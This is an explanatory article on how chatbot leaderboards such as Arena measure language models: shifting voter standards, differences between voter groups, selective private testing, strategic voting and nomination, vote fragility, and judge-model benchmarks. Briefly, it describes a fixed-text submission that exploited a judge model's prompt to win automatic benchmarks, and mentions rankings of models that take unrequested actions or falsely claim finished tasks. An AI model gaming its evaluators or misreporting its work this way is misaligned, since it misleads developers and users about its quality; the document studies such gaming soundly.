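The constant accounts for the quality of both models, so β reflects only how verdicts on the same pair change over time. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the "both are bad" share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

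Harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, or a redesigned voting page could also have produced such a rise. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations, then checked whether individual voters had changed or new voters had replaced old ones.

| Votes or adjustment | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
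| Only easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only within periods when the voting page stayed the same | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise persists in every row. People became harsher over time, and later newcomers started with higher standards than earlier ones. Using a strong model didn't make someone's next vote harsher, so the change seems to come from longer experience with AI. Over the same period, the models on Arena improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

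Choices between the two answers were much more stable. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, with a margin of error of about two percentage points over the period. Its share fell during 2023, but few people were voting then.

A rise in "both are bad" votes can still affect a ranking. If each of these votes counts as half a win for each model, the models look closer together. Suppose one model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 64% to 56% of the total because more people reject both answers. The model's lead shrinks from about 75 points to about 66, even though it still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

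Chen and colleagues propose correcting absolute verdicts with frozen reference pairs, which are pairs of unchanged models that stay in the voting. If the share of "both are bad" on the reference pairs rises by two points in a month, an evaluator subtracts two points from that month's share for other models. They tested this on 18 models, estimating the monthly changes for each one only from pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" on these models' pairs from 1.40 points to 0.19. It worked because the shift was largely common to all the models.

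Evaluators may not always want to correct for rising expectations. If people now need more from a model, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing corrected and uncorrected figures side by side. Developers have a related problem when they pool training data from different years, because an answer that people accepted in 2023 might not have satisfied them in 2024.

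The study's voting records contain no prompts or answers, so its adjustment for difficulty relies on labels that a language model assigned. It identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. Half of the votes were on pairs of models that were compared for only about two months, so the long trend is built from many short, overlapping ones. The votes also can't show whether voters are applying a higher threshold or reading more closely. If voters have become better at spotting mistakes, some of the harsher verdicts are also more accurate.

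## Whose preferences are being measured?

Even if Arena could remove all these influences from its votes, its ranking would still depend on who voted, because people want different things from an answer.

In a hypothetical vote on three models, Model A answers in a few lines, Model C explains everything at length, and Model B falls in between. Half the voters are programmers, who rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half are beginners, who rank them in the reverse order. The table shows how often the first model in each pair wins.

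| Pair | Programmers | Beginners | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 10% | 32.5% |
| B against C | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| A against C | 92% | 8% | 50% |

Across all voters, B beats each rival 67.5% of the time. It ranks first by 127 points, although neither group ranks it first. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three pooled results exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal that the voters disagree.

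A library that can pay for only one model should probably choose B anyway, since both groups like it almost as much as their favourite. A programmer choosing for herself should pick A, but A and C are tied in the ranking, even though programmers rarely vote for C.

The mix of voters also affects win rates. If programmers made up 90% of voters and everyone's preferences stayed the same, C's average win rate would fall from 41% to 15% and A's would rise from 41% to 67%.

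### The people who vote on Arena

Arena's public data contain very little about its voters. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) could compare groups of voters only by the language of their prompts in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

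The prompts suggest that they were right. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, whereas programming made up 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT's consumer plans. The two studies used different categories, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Over 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a question people use to expose models' mistakes. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons that began with a greeting, even though the answers often barely differed.

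People who write in different languages also disagree about models. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculated how likely two randomly drawn language groups were to prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, the probability was 42% to 47%, typically because English prompts produced different winners from Chinese, Polish or Russian ones. These differences may come from the models' command of each language as much as from the voters' tastes.

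### Studies that recruit their voters

To learn more about voters, researchers have to recruit them and ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Each person first answered a survey about their background and what they want from a language model. They then had up to six conversations with models: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two on a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words, which limited the effect of length on the ratings.

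In the survey, participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and ratings across most of the scale.

The rankings depended on who voted and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr-7B, an open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. These shifts are among the largest, and some of the movement is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

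They also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. When the choosers were 100 white Americans, the average American did at least as well as with 100 representative choosers, but Americans who weren't white did worse. No model was people's first choice more than half the time. The most popular one in the US sample was chosen first 45% of the time when shown next to three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

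Prolific's own study, HUMAINE, had many more voters and a narrower population. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and Britain and balanced them across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and then judged which was better overall and on four separate qualities. There were 28 models in all. The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to ties and to differences between groups:

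P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν), where η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3.

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's share in the census. Because the adjustments are only added together, the formula would miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

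Preferences varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

These shifts may look larger than they are, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart and a tiny change in score could move one several places. Each model also averaged only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, which adds noise. But the ethnic and political groups were about as large as the age groups, so noise alone wouldn't explain why age mattered roughly twice as much.

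Scale AI built SEAL Showdown, its voting service, partly to show such differences. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes it as ranking models by region, profession and age group, using votes from unpaid volunteers who get free access to expensive models. Scale AI advertises "representative rankings" from users in more than 100 countries. But according to its technical report, 88.6% of users have a degree, 58.2% are between 18 and 34, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Showdown has users from more countries than HUMAINE, but few from the older age group that ranked some models very differently in HUMAINE.

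### Crowds and experts

Some disagreements between voters are matters of taste, but in others one side is wrong. To see how often Arena's voters were wrong, Chiang and colleagues gave experts 160 random comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

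| Who is compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% agreement | 73.8% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. But the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 76% to 81% of comparisons, and the experts preferred it in 83% to 89%. If ties are left out, two people who favoured it that often but otherwise chose at random would agree in 67% to 75% of cases. Such one-sided contests provide little evidence of how well a crowd separates two strong models. The students were also careful readers rather than specialists in whatever subject came up.

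Mathematics allows a stricter test because the answers are right or wrong. Jung and colleagues selected Arena comparisons on problems with a definite answer and had two language models mark both replies. The models agreed on the marks in 2,143 comparisons. In 23% of these, exactly one reply was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as wrong choices, and the models may have made some of the same errors. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as taxes and discounts.

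One remedy is to let only specialists vote. Clinicians vote on their own site, MedArena, which also uses Bradley–Terry. Experts can also write criteria for others to apply. Neither approach settles questions of value, though. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on political or historical disputes in which only one answer took a side. That answer won 54% of the votes, too close to half to show a preference. A historian can correct the dates in such an answer, but has no special authority to decide whether a model should take a side, or which one.

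### Letting users set the weights

Separate rankings for each group would help the programmers and beginners in the example, but each ranking would be less precise, because splitting a site's votes among four equal groups doubles the width of every confidence interval. People within a group disagree too. In PRISM, people who asked practically the same question still preferred different answers.

Jung and colleagues let users choose which subjects count toward the ranking. They had a language model describe each Arena prompt in a few words, grouped the descriptions into 400 narrow topics, and arranged these under 53 broader ones. On their experimental leaderboard, a user selects topics, gives each a weight, reads sample prompts to check that they fit, and sees how the ranking changes.

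A model's rank in one category can differ greatly from its overall rank. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company that wants a model to clean up spreadsheets would miss those three if it looked only at the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

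Ten people with experience in AI tried the leaderboard in 45-minute sessions, and Jung and colleagues took their responses as a sign that the leaderboard makes rankings easier to interpret. A study that small can't show that it helps people choose better models. The weights also apply only to the subjects of prompts, so a teacher who selects educational prompts still gets the verdicts of whoever asked Arena about education, many of whom may be programmers.

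### Choosing a mix of models

Khalaf and colleagues give up the single winner. They start from maximal lotteries, the solution to the game between two players that Ma and colleagues also use. For each pair of models, the margin is

M_ij = (votes for i − votes for j) / (votes for i + votes for j).

A lottery gives each model i a probability p_i. It is maximal if, for every opponent j,

Σ p_i M_ij ≥ 0.

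No single model beats the mix on average. Suppose D beats E in 60% of votes, E beats F in 70%, and F beats D in 80%. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the maximal lottery picks D with probability 1/3, E with 1/2 and F with 1/6. Against D, the mix loses by 0.2 when it picks E, which happens half the time, and wins by 0.6 when it picks F, which happens a sixth of the time, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin against E and F is also zero.

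Maximal lotteries don't assume that every model has one fixed strength, and adding copies of a model doesn't change the other models' chances. But they can be very sensitive to who votes. In the example with programmers and beginners, B beats both rivals whenever programmers make up between 12% and 88% of voters, so the lottery picks B every time. At 90%, A narrowly beats B, and the lottery switches entirely to A, which beginners like least. (Bradley–Terry would still put B first, by a hair, because its order follows average win rates.)

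Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, whose probabilities are set to give the best result under the least favourable mix of voters. The evaluator decides how far the mix may differ from the one in the data. If the evaluator allows any mix, the robust lottery in the example always picks B, which wins at least 45% of votes against either rival in both groups, whereas A would win only 8% against C among beginners.

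On Arena votes grouped by language, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version spread it over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones on votes held back for testing.

A company could use the result as a shortlist or assign its users to the models at random, though few people would want their assistant chosen that way. Someone also has to decide which groups to consider. If nobody recorded people's ages, a lottery that protects Polish speakers does nothing to protect people over 55.

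### The case for one public ranking

Many choices have to be made for everyone at once. A school that licenses one model for all its pupils needs the best compromise, and averaging the preferences of the right people is a sensible way to find it. Kirk and colleagues' simulations also support pooling. Choices based on larger samples suited the population better, and samples drawn from everyone mostly did better than samples from one group.

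Very different groups of voters have also agreed on a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and it beat every rival in the Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues used. It also led Showdown until style control dropped it to fourth, so a shared liking for long answers may explain part of the agreement. Prolific's article *HUMAINE* (2025), which covered an earlier round with 27 models, concluded that differences between groups weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Prolific sells access to carefully selected participants, so it had little reason to understate those differences.

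A single ranking also leaves less room for selective advertising, because 22 group rankings give a company 22 chances to claim first place. Ranking by group requires people to disclose their age, ethnicity or politics, which many visitors to a free website would rather not do.

A single ranking can be weighted to represent a population, not just the people who choose to vote. HUMAINE's overall ranking, for example, takes its weights from the census. Its publishers can still show how much each model's rank varies between groups, so that a school with mostly young users knows when to look beyond the overall ranking.

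## Can a vote-based ranking be manipulated?

When buyers, investors and journalists all look at the same public ranking, companies have a strong reason to want the top place. Several companies have tested many versions of a model in private, which lets a company publish only the best score. A company can also tune a model to the tastes of Arena's voters, as Meta has done. People who want a certain model to win can vote dishonestly or choose prompts that suit it. The evidence on rigged votes comes from simulations on data that Arena released, so it shows only that rigging is possible.

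### Publishing the best of many tests

Suppose a company tests identical copies of one model, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. With one copy, the average error is zero. With two copies, at least one comes out high three quarters of the time, so on average the better result is too high by

¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5 points.

With five copies of the same model, all five score too low only once in 32 tries, and the best score is 9.4 points too high on average, even though the model hasn't improved.

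If errors in the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of N identical copies of a model will on average score c × σ above its true level. The constant c is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. A score based on 1,000 votes has a σ of at least about 11 points, so the expected excess is at least about 6 points for two copies, 17 for ten and 22 for 27.

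Companies usually test versions that differ in strength, so some of the gain is real. If true strength and luck each have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of ten versions scores about 24 points above the average version. Half of that lead is a real advantage with voters and half is luck. New votes gradually reduce the part due to luck. If the company's test produced 1,000 votes and the public adds 2,000, about a third of that part remains.

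### The Leaderboard Illusion and the reply

The best-known criticism of Arena's private testing came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several sources of data on about two million comparisons and 243 models. They disclose that eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed many of their claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

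| Subject | Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private tests | Only some companies seemed to know they could test many versions. Meta had 27 in the tests and Google 10 between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories had none. | Any developer may submit as many as the site has room for. Cohere itself had nine models in such tests in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. |
| Size of the advantage | About 50 points from 20 versions, in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in |
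| Identical copies | Two copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. | The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is noise. |
| Sampling | On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer it. |
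| Share of the data | Fully open models received 8.9%. | Open models made up 40.9%. |
| Value of the data | Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test. | ArenaHard isn't Arena. It has 500 fixed prompts and a judge model. |
| Retired models | The site had quietly retired 205 models but officially listed only 47. | The site will mark retired models clearly. |

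LMArena is right that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score could be off by about 20 points in either direction. But a company could still benefit from that noise by publishing the 1069 and withholding the 1052. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

The 50-point figure is less convincing. LMArena objects that it depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. By the formula above, the best of 20 versions gains 50 points only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. A test with 1,000 votes produces far less noise than that, so more than four fifths of the gain would come from versions that voters really prefer. The paper is also inconsistent, because its summary of the simulation reports a gain of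 about 100 points from only 10 versions.

LMArena's own figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone. For 50 identical copies of a model with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives about 14 points. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes. No user would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. Some developers let anyone download a model's parameters but keep the rest of their work private. Singh and colleagues count these open-weight models separately, at 29.7% of the data. Adding the fully open models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. Neither figure changes the finding that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

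Data from Arena could help a company win votes. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from Arena. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They justify using ArenaHard as a substitute for Arena by citing a 98.6% correlation between the two. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes the training would win.

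Singh and colleagues also accuse the site of having an unstated policy on private tests. LMArena replies that it published its rules in March 2024. But it also promises to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules didn't make this clear.

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Under the policy set out by LMArena (2025), higher-scoring models still appeared more often in September 2025, but by April 2026 models had roughly equal chances of appearing. Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, and removes the mark once enough new votes arrive.

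Arena hasn't adopted the two recommendations that would do most to reduce selective reporting: capping the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three, and publishing every score. It still sets no fixed limit, gives the results of private tests only to the developer, and lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model early. It also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

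### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it claimed in its announcement that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, according to the software developer Willison's blog. That version reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. It was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

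LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison also reproduces. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with* (2025) reports this rank but notes that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models. A fall of 30 places may therefore reflect only a small difference in votes.

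Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview that Willison quotes that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He used this to argue for caution about benchmarks. The ease of tuning also means that a company with enough staff and data can partly control how well it does on Arena.

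This required no dishonest votes. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, and if Meta had released that version, its rank would have accurately reflected their preferences. The rank might still have been a poor guide to usefulness, since the version's score fell when Arena later adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting. The more obvious problem was that people choosing a model to download saw a different model's score.

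Arena's policy now deals with that problem for companies that want a score listed before a model's full release. The April 2026 version requires these companies to confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one they will release, and to make it public within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. The September 2025 policy had no such rule, and Arena doesn't name Maverick as the reason for adding it. A company can still tune a model for Arena's voters, as long as it releases the same model to everyone else.

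### Votes and prompts meant to move the ranking

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated several attempts to raise a chosen model's ranking, using just over 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena's released data. They let the manipulators add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about 10% of the total, or up to ten copies of another model. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any of this on the live site.

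| Type of manipulation | What the manipulators do | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Vote for whichever answer helps the chosen model, even when it isn't one of the two in the comparison | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Vote honestly, but on prompts that suit the chosen model | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enter extra models that change how the chosen model compares with its rivals | 15 places |
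| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

All of these exploit the fact that a model's rank under Bradley–Terry, as under average win rates, depends partly on its rivals' results against each other and on which other models take part.

In the combined attack, one model rose 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Nomination alone usually raised a model by one to seven places. Strategic voting had a broader effect, raising 23 models by more than ten places and putting eight into the top five. Models were easiest to raise when several rivals had scores slightly above theirs, because a few extra points then put them ahead of the whole group.

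These simulations probably exaggerate the danger to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so 10% would mean over 500,000 votes. The smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the dataset and are more exposed. The main results for strategic voting also assume that manipulators can identify the anonymous models. Entering ten copies of a model would be difficult too, since Arena lists only publicly available models from the companies that developed them.

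Some of the same effects occur without manipulation. In the released votes, including or leaving out one family of models shifted other models by up to four places, even when the family itself was not counted in the ranking. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this shift.

### Defences

The researchers suggest a defence for each type of manipulation:

- **Against strategic voting**, a site can require voters to log in and verify their identity, so that one person can't pose as many. It can also look for people whose votes consistently help the same model, and stop visitors from skipping large numbers of comparisons. A group that spreads its dishonest votes among many honest ones would still be hard to detect.
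- **Against strategic prompting**, it can group prompts by language or subject and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of similar prompts has little effect. Checking for dishonest votes wouldn't help here, because the votes are sincere.
- **Against strategic nomination**, it can refuse to accept many similar models at once.

They also propose changing the ranking formula so that wins by weak models count for less. The evaluator first ranks the models by their win rates in direct comparisons. A win by the model in place r then gets the weight

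(1 − β) + β / r,

where β is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, every win counts the same, as in the ordinary method. At 0.75, which the researchers found to be the best compromise, a win by the leader has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth model has a weight of 0.325.

In their tests, this kind of weighting cut the largest gain through nomination from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. A site that used it would have to explain to developers why their wins count for less than the leader's, and the form of attack it protects against is fairly unlikely.

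### First place by two votes

A ranking can depend on a handful of votes even when nobody has rigged them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to check that the order had changed. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

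In both votes, one of these versions lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such an upset has an unusually strong effect on the result because the winner's predicted chance under Bradley–Terry was so low. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, classified both votes as untypical of what most users would prefer. Still, a site can't simply delete surprising votes, since some reflect real failures by good models.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
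|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result shows that this fragility isn't unique to online voting. When two competitors are almost level, a few results decide which one comes first, however many results there are in total. The researchers deliberately searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 are best treated as tied, which Arena's rank spread is meant to show. However, Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model was the sole leader even after accounting for confidence intervals, but lost that position when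 they removed a small share of the votes.

MT-Bench's ranking was more robust, probably because experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions, although it also ranked only six models. The researchers recommend that voting sites ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that reveal little about the models, and have someone check vote quality.

Close scores also make deliberate manipulation easier. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. That is a far smaller share than the 10% in the simulations of strategic voting, so a leaderboard's size protects its broad order better than the exact order at the top. Careless votes can also change the ranking. In another study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up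 to five places.

### Arena's customers

Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, and launched its paid service that September. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in funding and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. The paid service gives them and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users.

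Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026. Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and doesn't recur automatically, so Arena has to keep them using it. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

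Arena has an obvious conflict of interest, which TechCrunch put in its headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. In its defence, Arena says that the public casts the votes and that anyone can inspect its methods. In its October announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, Arena argued that fixed tests fail once models recognise them, so the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena also has a financial reason to be fair. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, notes that even the appearance of bias could hurt the company, because its business depends on people trusting the ranking.

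The critics at Cohere agree that a ranking should be neutral, but they argue that opaque rules and unequal access had already biased this one towards large companies. Their criticism predates the paid service, so it doesn't concern payments. It shows that Arena could favour large developers through the tests it runs for them and the data it shares, without changing any votes.

Open methods address only some of these concerns. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, and outsiders can't see the scores of private versions that a developer chose not to release. Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, including whether they take actions nobody asked for or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several models from OpenAI, an Arena customer, lead the preliminary list. Their positions may well be deserved, but outsiders would need the underlying data to check.

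## Can a language model replace a human judge?

A developer who changes a model every few days can't wait each time for the 1,000 votes that Arena requires. A judge model returns a verdict within seconds. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* put the cost of testing one model with 1,000 such verdicts at about $25 in 2024. Whether a judge model can replace people depends on whether the evaluator wants it to predict what people would choose or to judge correctly. These goals conflict whenever voters miss an error or reward a long answer.

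### What the judge model receives

The judge's prompt leaves out the models' names and asks for one of two kinds of verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10.

Pairwise comparison requires many more verdicts as the number of models grows. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so comparing them all on 80 questions takes 15,200 verdicts, while grading each answer once takes 1,600. But Zheng and colleagues, who described both formats in their 2023 MT-Bench study, warn that single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge changes. As a compromise, many tests compare every model with the same baseline model.

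The prompt can also include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. Asking it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, but it often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate conversation and then received its own solution as a reference, it made this error 3 times.

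The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time, and favoured the second 5% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer 75% of the time. The test was hard because people might also struggle to choose between such similar answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that five newer judges gave consistent verdicts 78.5% to 89.4% of the time when comparing answers from different models.

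The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times and a tie otherwise. Evaluators can also average the two verdicts, or ask once with the answers in random order, which works well over thousands of comparisons. These methods keep a model from benefiting from its position, but they can't recover the information lost when a judge reacts only to the order. For example, if a judge always picked the first answer, every comparison would be a tie after swapping.

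### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Three tests from 2023 and 2024 established how evaluators use judge models. The first, MT-Bench, has questions in eight categories, such as writing, roleplay and coding. A model's result is the average of GPT-4's scores for its 160 answers, including its answers to follow-up questions.

AlpacaEval uses about 800 instructions, most without follow-ups. A judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the result is a win rate. Version 2.0 can optionally adjust the win rate for answer length.

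LMSYS built Arena-Hard in 2024 from 200,000 prompts that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena. A program sorted the prompts into more than 4,000 topics, and language models checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity and complexity. LMSYS then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, and rates them on a five-step scale. Large losses count more than narrow ones when a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the ratings to produce scores.

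LMSYS compared the three tests with Arena's English ranking, using 20 models from April 2024:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts judged per model | 160 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of models with non-overlapping confidence intervals | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with Arena | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |

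Agreement here covers only pairs of models that Arena can separate. A test gains a point for confidently ranking such a pair in the same order as Arena, loses a point for confidently ranking it in the opposite order, and gets nothing if it can't separate the two. Arena separated 85.8% of pairs, so MT-Bench, which separated only 22.6%, couldn't score much above 26%. MT-Bench ordered nearly all the pairs it separated the same way as Arena, but it separated too few to be much use for comparing similar models.

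Arena-Hard's good result depended on the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, agreement with Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%.

The judges and baselines of all three tests are now several generations old. Evaluators in 2026 still use the same procedure, but more often with current judges and prompts chosen for the purpose, as Yoon and colleagues did in their study of IFBench. Many also give the judge written criteria for each task.

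These tests were also easy to fool. In 2024, another group of researchers, led by Xiaosen Zheng, showed that a "model" that returned the same text to every request could get high win rates on automatic benchmarks. The text exploited the way the judge processed its prompt. A human voter would have rejected it immediately, so a high score from a judge model is weak evidence of quality until someone has read some of the answers.

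### How often judges and people agree

For MT-Bench, 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared answers from six models. Zheng and colleagues then calculated how often two randomly chosen judges gave the same verdict. These are the figures for the opening questions:

| Who is compared | All verdicts, including ties | Only where both picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
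| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two judges guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

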